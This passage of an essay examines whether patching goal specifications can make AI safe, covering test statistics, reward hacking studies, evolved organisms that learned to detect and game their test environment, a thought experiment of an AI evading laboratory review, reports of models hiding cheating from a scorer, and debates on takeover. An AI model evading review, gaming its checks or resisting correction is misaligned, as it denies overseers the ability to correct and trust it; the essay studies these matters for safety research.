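*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He and colleagues, 2025) tests revisions to written rules. The researchers had a panel of language models judge whether responses complied with the rules, using 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. When the panel disagreed about a rule, an automated process rewrote it to reduce the disagreement, much as a legislature amends an unclear law. The researchers also tried leaving the rules unchanged and giving the panel principles for interpreting them, like those courts use to read statutes. Both methods made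 the panel's judgments significantly more consistent.

Consistent readings make a rule more predictable, but not necessarily right. Every member of the panel could agree on a reading that the rule's author would reject, just as British tax inspectors and employers could agree that a carpet was not gold. The scenarios also came from ordinary conversations, in which few people were looking for a way around the rules, so a rule that was clear in those cases could still have a loophole that an optimizer would find.

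## Designer foresight, optimizer search and estimates of what remains

A designer who has no more objections to the specification must decide whether to stop patching or keep testing. A long run of tests without a failure seems like a good reason to stop, and a short calculation sets an upper limit on what such a run can prove.

### What clean tests establish

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, the chance that it passes n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, the designer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

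After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.03%, which allows up to 3,000 expected failures in 10 million uses. Lowering that to one expected failure would take 30 million clean tests. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that.

The count of tests also restarts after each patch, because the earlier tests were run on a different specification. Rerunning them adds little evidence if the designer wrote the patch with them in mind.

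### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

When tests do produce failures, the designer can ask how many of the failures still to come will be of kinds nobody has seen. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed an estimate for problems of this sort while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all failures seen

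Suppose a household robot fails 200 of 20,000 tests. Three common kinds of failure account for 188 of the failures, and 12 other kinds occur once each. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%. This is because a failure picked at random from the 200 has a 12 in 200 chance of being of a kind not found among the other 199, and the next failure should be of a new kind about as often.

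If the designer patches all 15 kinds perfectly, the failure rate should fall from 1% to about 6% of 1%, or 0.06%. That is a large improvement, but still about 6,000 failures in 10 million uses. The estimate doesn't show how many more patches are needed, because the 6% could come from a single kind of failure that the tests happened to miss or from 600 rare ones.

*STADS* (2018) applies the same idea to fuzzing, in which one program feeds generated inputs to another to try to make it crash. Even if nothing has crashed, the fuzzer may still be finding new paths through the code, and the chance that the next input reveals another path measures the remaining risk. In one example, the rough estimate of this chance was 2 in 100 million after 100 hours. Someone patching a goal specification could likewise record every new kind of behaviour, acceptable or not. If new kinds keep appearing, it is too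 early to stop testing.

### When an optimizer chooses the strategy

Both estimates assume that the strategies people will encounter come from the same random draw as the ones in the tests. An optimizer violates this assumption. Suppose that one in every 1,000 strategies is a loophole, and that every loophole scores higher than every honest strategy. Random tests would correctly put the failure rate at 0.1%. But if the optimizer considers many random strategies and uses the one that scores best, it fails much more often:

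| Strategies the optimizer considers | Chance that it uses a loophole |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% |

The designer could instead test the system that the optimizer produces. The rule of three then holds for that system, under the conditions of the tests. It says much less about what will happen if somebody trains the system again, because each training run counts as only one trial, however often the designer tests the result. Five clean training runs are compatible with a 45% chance that the next run ends in a loophole. (With so few trials, 3/n is too rough, and this figure comes from the exact formula.)

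The Good–Turing estimate can be even more misleading. Suppose the cleaning robot repeats its dustbin trick 1,000 times. All 1,000 failures are of one kind, so no kind has occurred exactly once, and the estimated chance of a new kind is zero. But when the owner bans the trick, the robot immediately starts knocking over flowerpots, which is a new kind of failure.

*STADS* covers searches by a program whose methods the tester knows. A related article, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), extends such estimates to an attacker only if the attacker has "similar or less resources" and a fuzzer no more efficient than the tester's. A developer who expects more capable models next year can't assume that this condition will hold.

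Tests can also differ from use in ways that have nothing to do with the optimizer. In an example from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a robot's reward depends on a program that recognizes types of terrain. The robot then encounters lava, which its designer never considered. The program's classification of the lava is meaningless, so the reward for crossing it is arbitrary and the robot may drive into it. More successful tests on familiar terrain would not have made this less likely.

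### Forecasting failures from near misses

The rule of three counts all clean tests equally, although some come much closer to failure than others. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once might still comply with it once in a million attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability of compliance for each request in a small test, then use the highest values to forecast the risk across many more requests.

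Suppose the most effective 1% of requests each work with a probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and the most effective 0.1% with a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the requests are ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the best request in 10,000 will work about once in 100 attempts, and the best in 100,000 about once in ten. A designer who had sent each of 1,000 requests once would probably have seen no failures. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest values, because −log(−log p) often rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of requests.

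The researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast how likely the most dangerous of 10,000 to 90,000 other requests was to produce a particular harmful answer. Forecasts from 900 requests for 90,000 others were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests rather than only the most dangerous ones. Underestimates are the worse error here because they encourage developers to stop too soon.

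Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single request works reliably. For example, if 100,000 people each send a request that works once in 50,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%.

In another experiment, the researchers gave a model many sets of background instructions, such as telling it to act as a medical or sales assistant. They forecast how often the worst instructions would make it choose to gain power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The model was answering multiple-choice questions, and it might act differently in an open-ended task.

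These forecasts improve on counting clean tests, since they can give a designer reason to keep patching even when no test has failed. But they cover only more requests of the same kind, sent to the same model. The researchers did not test users who adapt their requests after each refusal, and they checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the original test.

### What designers fail to foresee

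Experiments on people who write reward functions give little reason to be confident that a designer who can't rely on random tests can instead anticipate loopholes by thinking carefully about the specification.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a very simple task. A simulated creature lives on a grid of 16 or 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the goal is to keep it from being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. Each participant set just four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

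A reward of 1 point whenever the creature isn't hungry, and 0 otherwise, specifies the task exactly. All the available training algorithms could learn from this reward, yet 97% of the participants added rewards or penalties to guide the creature, and 53% submitted a reward function that encouraged the wrong behaviour in at least one arrangement of the food and water. Of the functions, 83% worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

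One participant used these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The creature's best policy under these rewards is to drink forever and never eat. It can collect 0.3 points at every step by standing at the water and drinking, whereas a trip to the food risks thirst on the way. Each number looks reasonable as a judgment of how good its condition is, and most participants ranked the conditions this way. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

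Trial and error caused a different problem, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting because the designer has fitted the reward to one training setup. Participants tried about four reward functions on average. Of the 22 who had tried several and submitted one that worked in the easiest arrangements, 15 had rejected another that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard training algorithms. With one algorithm, a participant's rejected function scored 138,092 and their submitted one scored 1,031.

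They also ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well a system trained on each performed the real task. When they changed a single setting of the training algorithm, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (correlations of 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean an identical order). The scores measure performance during training, so a low score may reflect slow learning rather than a loophole. Even so, a designer who patches a reward until it works with one optimizer has learned little about how it will work with another.

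The study used only one task, and the participants, mostly students, had only an hour. Professionals with more time might do better, but they usually work on tasks with far more than four numbers to set.

### Exploits that surprised experts

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from researchers who use simulated evolution, an optimizer that repeatedly copies the best candidates with random changes. In one case, William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a well-tested model of the forces between them. The program put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to rule this out, and the program found another arrangement that broke a different physical law. The physicists then gave up on the collaboration.

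Charles Ofria had more success, but he needed three attempts. He was studying self-copying digital organisms and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever an organism mutated, he measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

- The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment, which always supplied the same inputs, and to stop copying themselves there. Once back in the main environment, they copied themselves faster than before.
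- Ofria gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. Some organisms then used their faster method only some of the time, at random, so that they had a fair chance of passing the test.
- He stopped relying on the separate test and tracked copying speeds in the main environment, deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. This worked.

The first two patches changed how the test was run, while the last one measured what Ofria wanted to control, in the place where it mattered. The rule of three can also mislead here, because once organisms survive by passing a test, a long record of clean tests may mean only that they have evolved to pass it.

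Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions, favouring the most striking, so the collection can't show how often experts miss exploits. They also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was predictable. Most of these exploits look obvious once explained, so a designer who reads such a list may overestimate their chances of foreseeing the next one.

### Choosing tests that expose the reward

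Designers can get help with choosing what to test. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, describe a method that treats the designer's reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a complete statement of it. The method follows the suggestion in *Inverse Reward Design* that a reward written for certain situations is reliable only in those situations, and it uses that idea to search for problems:

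1. The designer writes a reward function that works in a few situations.
2. The program assembles many other reward functions that would explain the designer's choice about equally well.
3. It looks for a new situation in which learning the designer's wishes would rule out as many of these as possible.
4. The designer sees what the system would do there and revises the reward, and the process repeats.

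He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane, with simulated designers and then with 14 robotics experts. In both cases, it led to better rewards than choosing situations at random or choosing the most crowded roads. Earlier versions of the reward had usually dealt with crowded roads already, even though these look like the hardest tests. One of the most useful tests was a road with only two other cars, on which the current reward caused a crash.

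The program also found failures that a checklist would have missed. The researchers had written seven rules against bad driving, including colliding and leaving the road. The car broke none of them in some of the situations that experts rated worst, such as one in which it narrowly avoided a collision.

The method is not guaranteed to find a failure, and it can propose only situations that its simulator can represent, so a simulator without lava would never reveal the problem with lava. Later methods, such as those in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* and in work by Zhong and colleagues, have automated more of the loop.

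### Abrupt changes as systems become more capable

Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues depend on a smooth trend, but Pan and colleagues showed in 2022 that trends can break when the system itself changes. They trained networks of different sizes on nine flawed proxies, in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and the video game Riverraid. On five of the proxies, larger networks did worse by the true measure. On four of those five, performance held up as the networks grew, then dropped sharply at a certain size as the networks switched to a different strategy, as with the cars that blocked a slip road.

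The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the cases where reward hacking occurred, so checking that they usually agreed would have given a designer little warning. The correlation describes behaviour the system already shows, and it may not hold for a new strategy.

Greater ability did not always cause harm. In the game Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the player for surviving while firing as few shots as possible, whereas the true measure was the game's normal score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points, although some found a bug that kept the plane from moving.

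Pan and colleagues also tested whether programs could detect the bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small network known to behave acceptably. The detectors had to rank bad policies above acceptable ones, and guessing would get this right half the time. The best reached 89% on one task, but every detector fell below 60% on at least one other.

These networks were small, and the researchers had made their proxies faulty on purpose, so the number of abrupt changes doesn't predict how often they will occur elsewhere. In more recent work on language models, Zhong and colleagues patched tests with one model and attacked them with a stronger one, and many exploits still worked. They compared only two models, so their result can't show whether the change was gradual or sudden.

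### Searching for loopholes first

The designer has some advantages over the optimizer, including the ability to search for loopholes before anyone relies on the specification. In 1997, Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design a system for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The search almost immediately found solutions with perfect scores. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the value became zero, which the simulator counted as a gentle landing. Lehman and colleagues report that this experience led Feldt to propose evolution as a way of testing software.

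AI systems can now search for exploits in specifications written in code or ordinary language, and a designer can give them information that other attackers lack, such as the scoring program's code. The designer also has to decide which systems to use. Jones and colleagues considered a choice between a cheap model that could write many attacks and a better model that could write fewer for the same cost. Their forecasts picked the more effective option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the right choice. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

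Using two different searchers also gives an estimate of how many loopholes remain. Suppose each finds 100 loopholes, and only five are on both lists. The second searcher found 5% of the first one's loopholes, so it probably found about 5% of all loopholes, which suggests a total of around 2,000. If 99 are on both lists, the total is probably about 101. These estimates assume that the searchers work independently and that all loopholes are equally easy to find. If both tend to find the same easy ones, as similar AI models may, the true total is higher than the estimate.

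A search can also mislead because, as Jones and colleagues point out, it may uncover failures so rare that they would never occur in use, and may miss others because it covered the wrong cases. Searching and forecasting therefore produce different errors, so a designer has reason to do both.

### Restricting the options

Designers can also limit what the optimizer can do. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin held a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe contest on an infinite board. One evolved program won many games by making its first move extremely far away. Its opponents tried to store a board large enough to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. Limiting the size of the board would have prevented this without affecting normal play.

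Pan and colleagues restricted the network's control in their traffic simulation by rounding the cars' acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen number, with larger numbers giving coarser control. Coarser control left the proxy score, the designer's own measure, about the same but raised the true reward.

A designer can impose a restriction without knowing which loopholes it removes, but it can remove good strategies too. The restriction also has to hold against a system that may benefit from getting around it. This is much easier to ensure when restricting the size of a game board than when restricting an AI agent with internet access.

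### Stopping the optimizer early

The example of one loophole in every 1,000 strategies also shows why it can help to optimize less. If an optimizer picks the best of ten random strategies, its choice will on average score higher than about 91% of all strategies, and the chance of a loophole is 1%. If it picks the best of 1,000, its choice will on average score higher than 99.9%, but the chance of a loophole is 63%. Searching beyond the first ten strategies therefore adds most of the risk but little of the benefit. A designer can't calculate the best place to stop without knowing how common loopholes are and how well they score.

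Training can follow a similar pattern. On another Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, Pan and colleagues found that the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell as training continued. Stopping at the right time would have preserved most of the gain. But the proxy kept rising after the true reward began to fall, so watching the proxy would not have shown when to stop. The researchers could see the turning point because their simulator also calculated the true reward.

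A designer without that measure needs another source of judgment, such as people who compare the system's latest behaviour with earlier versions and say when it is no longer improving. They have to be able to recognize the loophole and look often enough to catch an abrupt change. Stopping early also doesn't make the reward safe for longer training, as the repaired insulin reward showed.

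## The case against safety by patching, and the replies

Developers who patch today's AI systems can normally write another patch if the first one fails. The main argument against patching as a route to safety concerns systems capable enough to take that ability away:

1. As an AI system becomes more capable, it can consider strategies that were previously beyond it.
2. Patches cover only the failures that designers have seen or foreseen.
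3. Beyond some level of capability, a failure can be permanent, because it kills the people who would fix it or because the system can stop them from changing it.
4. The loop must therefore converge before any system reaches that level.
5. Nobody can confirm in advance that it has, because designers can safely test only systems that are less capable than that.

The happiness example is this argument in story form. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply a version of the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task.

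The argument shows that a developer who relies on patching can't know that it has worked, but not that patching will fail. Patching also doesn't have to remove every loophole. If a robot vacuums up flowerpots, its owner can deal with that whenever she notices it. Only the strategies from which nobody could recover have to be absent or unattractive to the system. Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

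### Whether new abilities defeat old constraints

Few people dispute that more capable systems have more options. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects the range of possible actions to expand radically once AI systems become more powerful than humans, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. It is less clear that the new options must include an attractive way around the rules.

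One critic of the argument thinks people usually abandon the patching exercise too early. One person proposes a goal, another finds a loophole that lets the AI kill everyone, and after a few rounds they agree that the task is hopeless. That conclusion requires what the critic calls the "unbeatability hypothesis", the claim that the risk stays high however many constraints the designer adds. If the constraints instead lower the risk from 99% to 90% and then to 80%, the exercise looks more like ordinary debugging.

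On this view, a constraint can work by making a takeover too hard for the system or less rewarding than the honest route, even if a takeover remains possible. For example, suppose an AI that runs a factory gets credit for at most one million paperclips. Honest production has a 99% chance of earning full credit, a takeover has a 60% chance, and either earns nothing if it fails. Honest production is then worth 990,000 paperclips on average, and a takeover is worth 600,000. Without the cap, a takeover that could produce a trillion paperclips would be worth 600 billion.

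The cap deters a takeover only while honest work is the more reliable route. If the system became 99.9% sure that a takeover would succeed, the takeover would be worth 999,000 paperclips, slightly more than honest work.

The critic expects any single limit to have loopholes, so he or she combines several. The AI may make at most one million paperclips, within a year and for under $10,000, without causing any human death or shortening the lives of any group by more than ten years. If the AI had only a deadline, it might release a self-replicating machine that kept working after the year ended. The ban on causing deaths is meant to prevent this, since such a machine would eventually kill someone. The AI might get around that ban, if it were the only limit, by freezing everyone on Earth. But freezing billions of people without one fatal accident would be extremely hard, and the AI would have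 no reason to keep them frozen after the deadline.

A commenter objected that severe constraints make a system less useful. An AI that considers only the next minute is unlikely to be good at long-term planning, and one that pursues only small goals can't solve a problem that nobody knows how to divide into small parts. The critic replied that every application probably allows some constraints that would greatly reduce the risk. A cap of a trillion paperclips would hardly inconvenience a manufacturer, yet it would remove almost all of the benefit of converting the universe into paperclips. Developers also have reasons to accept such limits, including lawsuits and regulation.

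This is a good reply to the claim that constraints never help. It is less convincing about combining many constraints, because they may share a weakness. A system that could falsify its own records might defeat the deadline, the budget and the count of deaths together, much as some GPU programs tampered with the function that reports elapsed time. The critic accepts that an AI might hack its clock and suggests adding constraints on how it interacts with the clock, but those constraints would need protection too.

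The reply also applies mainly to the first very capable systems. The critic expects these systems to be unable to take over while constrained, because more intelligent systems are harder to build. That could provide valuable time, but later systems will be more capable, and the constraints would have to improve at least as fast.

### Whether patches can cover what nobody has seen

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) starts from the premise that people will probably survive if they can see problems with AI and fix them one at a time. Wentworth therefore recommends focusing on situations where they can't.

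In one such situation, nobody thinks to ask the right question. In Wentworth's example, a man asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The generator works perfectly, and he publishes the plans. He never asks whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. The AI would have told him that it could, but testing how well the generator powers his house would not have revealed this.

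He could ask the AI what else he should check, but he might not be able to judge the answer. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching someone make gunpowder by a strange process involving dung, coal and brimstone. One AI warns that the powder will explode, and another claims that the process lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right, even if they argue in front of him. He could test the powder, but that would mean mixing explosives in his own backyard on the instructions of an AI he has no reason to trust.

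Other failures appear too slowly for testing to catch. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a short laboratory test would not have revealed the harm it did to people over decades. Penalizing visible misbehaviour can also teach a system to hide it, just as programmers might stop their software from reporting errors if their manager docked their pay for each error message.

Wentworth's most basic objection is that designers may not know what they want. He quotes Paul Christiano's example of Bob, who is deciding whether to vote for Alice. Someone can learn by trial and error which messages win Bob's vote, but not whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano expected people to manage for a while by improving their measures and adding restrictions, until the whole system became too complicated for them to understand.

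Even when designers know which behaviour to prevent, the system may reach the same result by a route the patch doesn't cover. In one thought experiment, an AI sends experiments to a human-run laboratory. Its developers have trained it to abandon any thought about deceiving people. The AI notices that long, unusual instructions cause delays because the staff review them. It can't think about avoiding review, so it keeps getting stuck. It then uses a general problem-solving technique, translating the situation into an abstract network with weighted connections. In that form, it finds that the delays are shorter if it sends a dozen small requests first and waits for a particular weekday. The AI has learned to evade review without any thought that its training taught it to recognize as deceptive.

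Nobody expects an AI to reason in exactly this way, but the example matters because the AI uses only techniques that its developers want it to have, and banning them would make it much less useful. The patch also leaves the AI's reason for evading review in place, as the patches to the shutdown button did in Arbital's example. The developers would have to ensure that evading review never helped the AI, or understand its thinking well enough to know that it would never combine its techniques in this way.

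Some patches also prevent failures that nobody has seen yet. When Mozilla froze JavaScript prototypes in Firefox, it blocked attacks that nobody had tried. Language models may also need fewer examples than earlier systems because they learn about human values from their training text. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough, told Transformer that models now understand these values "fairly innately". The thought experiment suggests a limit to this advantage, since a system can fully understand what people mean by deception and still find another way to get what deception would have achieved.

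### The comparison with aircraft

Aviation is a good example of successful patching, and Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default*, expects AI safety to develop in the same way. If metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators require engine inspections. Engineers also test aircraft before flight, build in backup parts and monitor for signs of trouble, so they don't have to wait for a crash. They have no general theory of why aircraft crash, and they don't try to prevent accidents in aircraft that nobody has invented yet.

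Decker was arguing against AI 2040, a plan to pause the development of advanced AI and use AI to research alignment. He doubts that researchers can learn much about systems that don't exist, and notes that people who worried about AI in the 2000s did not anticipate modern machine learning. A commenter replied that the plan calls for a slowdown only once developers have very capable systems to study. Both therefore want to learn from real systems, but they disagree about whether developers should keep making them more powerful during that research.

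Scott Alexander replied with a story on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and asked whether the same method would work on its main character, Decker. Decker falls into Hell, where slow-witted demons enslave him and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. After a while he does neither. The demons then plan to clone him and his friends until humans outnumber demons a thousand to one, and to make the clones stronger than the demons. When Decker asks how they will control the clones, they say that beatings have always worked and that they will deal with new problems as they appear. One demon also hits him for asking, thinking this solves the problem.

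The demons have plenty of evidence, but all of it comes from slaves who know that rebellion would fail. Aircraft don't present this difficulty, because an aircraft behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. Inspecting its engines doesn't make its wings more likely to crack, and it doesn't search for another way to crash after engineers fix a fault.

Alexander places AI systems somewhere between people and aircraft. His evidence is the July 2026 incident, in which models that had already had ordinary honesty training tried to hide their cheating from a scoring program. He accepts in a footnote that this evidence is limited, because some research suggests that bad behaviour learned in one kind of training doesn't immediately spread to very different settings, and because developers may stop giving models the impossible tasks that encouraged the cheating.

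Decker also suggests using AI systems to monitor one another. He compares this to a dictatorship that can read its citizens' minds, which ought to be more stable than an ordinary one. The same commenter pointed out that researchers can't yet read an AI's motives reliably and that the monitors would be less capable than the systems they watched. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, told Transformer that simple ways of using AI to supervise AI had worked better than he expected, but that many things start to break down once models are far beyond human ability.

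The comparison with aviation is most useful for errors that bring the system no benefit, such as a misunderstood instruction or a gap in its knowledge. It is much less reassuring about behaviour that helps the system score well.

### Whether there will be a last chance to patch

Yudkowsky and Soares believe people could solve alignment with enough attempts, as they did with flight, but that a failure with superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler quotes their description of a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Designers can test their ideas only before the gap, but those ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try".

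A patch can remove the ability to make further patches. Yudkowsky, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives the example of Viking 1, a probe that landed on Mars. Its engineers had designed it to accept software updates by radio, which made many faults repairable. In November 1982, after six years on Mars, they sent an update to manage its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the probe could not receive a correction, and the engineers never regained contact.

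Others doubt that AI developers will reach a comparable point without warning. Garriga-Alonso argues that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, because progress has been smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, says that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. This is the main case for releasing systems gradually. Each release exposes a slightly more capable system to real use, and developers can use the faults they find to improve the safeguards on the next one.

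*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* likewise argues that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a single threshold beyond which everything is lost. In the comments, its author, who works on alignment, accepts that AI systems could eventually be powerful and widely used enough to cause a catastrophe if they all turned malicious. But he expects increasingly large failures before then, because otherwise successive generations of models would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

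A rough calculation shows the appeal of this reply. Suppose ten successive models have harmful aims, and each has a 30% chance of revealing them before any model is able to take over. If these chances are independent, the probability that none of the ten reveals its aims is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But the chances may not be independent. If every model behaves well because misbehaviour would fail, ten well-behaved models provide little more evidence than one.

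*A non-review* calls it unlikely that a model would wait for a later generation to act, since waiting requires it to care about what its successors achieve. Critics reply that a model doesn't need a long-term plan to behave differently once a takeover would succeed. The book's online supplement, which a comment on *A non-review* reproduces, compares the problem to testing whether Bob would make a trustworthy dictator by first making him mock dictator of a small town. The townspeople can still overpower him, so his good behaviour there reveals little about what he would do with an army. Its author responds that Bob would instead rise gradually, from intern to manager to mayor of a real town, with real opportunities to misbehave at every stage.

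Gradual promotion is a much better test than a mock dictatorship, but it doesn't include the situation that matters most. It also helps only if people respond to what they see. The non-review concedes that developers might explain away the warnings, in which case they would have had many chances and missed them all.

### What earlier systems can reveal about later ones

If failures can become permanent, whether patching works depends on how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. According to a comment on *Irretrievability*, Christiano has complained that Yudkowsky often confuses the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt with the claim that they can't learn anything about it from earlier experiments. Christiano has said that he expects to learn a lot from experiments.

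Yudkowsky denies ever making the stronger claim. His example is the Mars Observer, a NASA probe launched in 1992. Its engineers had experience from earlier missions, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant laws of physics. They still lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit, probably because fuel vapour had leaked through a valve during 11 months in space and then exploded. Lessons from earlier probes helped them get close to success but weren't enough. Yudkowsky thinks that the change from a safe AI to one that could kill everyone will be far greater than the change from a test chamber to space, and that AI researchers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probe.

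Another commenter concluded that both sides accept that earlier experiments teach something, and disagree only about how much of it will still apply. Examples of engineering disasters can't settle this, because many machines do work the first time in new conditions. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, as a commenter on the non-review pointed out.

The same dispute arises even if alignment is fairly easy. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, has said that developers are up to the challenge if they only have to train away easily detected misbehaviour. He and his colleague Chris Olah compare this level of difficulty to building the steam engine. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disagrees. In 1769, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and allegedly crashed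 it into a wall. He could have added brakes afterwards. A developer who leaves out the equivalent of brakes in a superintelligence may not be able to add it later, however simple the repair would have been. One commenter objected that the steam engine comparison was surely meant to describe a world in which developers can learn from such crashes.

Designers might try to avoid the problem by detecting failures early and switching the system off. Adler points out that the detector would then have to work the first time it mattered. He thinks extra layers of protection ought to improve reliability, but he wouldn't want to bet everyone's life on it. His hesitation seems right. Detecting failure is a narrower task than fully specifying human values, so it may be easier to get right, but a capable system may have a reason to defeat the detector.

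Developers might instead examine the system's internal workings and predict what it would do if it could take over. According to the book's supplement, this could work with a good enough theory of how the AI thinks. The theory would also have to predict how that thinking changes as the system becomes more capable, which no experiment on a weak system can fully test.

The claim that nobody can confirm convergence in advance is therefore the hardest of the argument's five steps to answer. Tests that find no failures put an upper limit on the failure rate only under the test conditions, and the same restriction applies to estimates of undiscovered loopholes. Optimists mostly accept this but think the remaining risk is fairly low. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human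 extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even without further progress on alignment. Greenblatt has written that the risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, but only with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, which may include outcomes other than extinction.

These figures are judgments, and they can change quickly. Six months after Dalrymple's estimate, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, one of the experts OpenAI brought in to investigate, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, according to Alexander. Even the lower estimates would be unacceptable in other industries. Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible, but says companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors. Leike is confident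 in gradual improvement, but says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman.

### Permitted lists

Arbital recommends that an AI operate only within categories of strategy that its designers have approved, instead of using any strategy they haven't prohibited. When a more capable system finds a new strategy, that strategy is then forbidden until someone approves it, rather than allowed until someone bans it. Mistakes under this approach tend to make the system refuse something useful, which its designers can usually correct without rushing.

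If designers approve complete plans one at a time, and recognize every bad plan, the loop ends in the sense that matters for safety. But a complicated job involves too many plans to approve individually, so designers would have to approve general categories or individual actions, which can have loopholes of their own. For example, a cleaning robot with permission to move around the house, vacuum the floor and empty its dustbin could still perform the dustbin trick.

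The number of possible plans grows quickly with their length. With 20 permitted actions, there are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, possible ten-step plans. A category of permitted action can also cover more as the system's abilities grow. Permission to "send a message" is fairly harmless for a system that reports the weather, but much less so for one that can persuade almost anyone of almost anything.

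A permitted list therefore shifts the repeated patching to the definitions of the categories. This is still an improvement when the categories are narrow, because the designer has fewer combinations to check and the system can't use a new kind of action. A permitted list helps least when developers want an AI to find solutions no person would have thought of, since they can't approve those in advance.

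### Systems that accept correction

A system could also treat its objective as uncertain and use corrections as information about what people want. Russell's hotel-booking robot works this way, which gives it a reason to let its owner switch it off. In this design, patching continues as part of the system's normal operation. The designer no longer has to foresee each loophole, but must ensure that the system never rules out the true objective and that people can still recognize what they object to.

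A related aim is corrigibility, in which a system lets people correct it or shut it down. Arbital grants that the happiness example might have ended less badly if the AI had kept checking every new kind of plan with its programmers, without deceiving them or resisting their edits. It adds that nobody should want to rely on this while giving the AI a goal known to be flawed.

Some people hope that partial corrigibility would be enough to start with, because an imperfect system that wanted to be corrected would help its developers remove its remaining faults. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers whether developers could carefully get from a somewhat corrigible AI to a fully corrigible one this way. Its author still thinks that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and probably fail.

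A system corrects itself by its own standards, which is a problem if those standards are wrong. In the comments on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, one person asked about an AI that isn't perfectly aligned but wants to be, and that regards its faults as bad habits. Another replied that such a system might improve its understanding of human flourishing, but only if flourishing is its target. If training had given it a slightly different target, which the commenter called "human schmourishing", it would get better at pursuing that target and resist attempts to change it.

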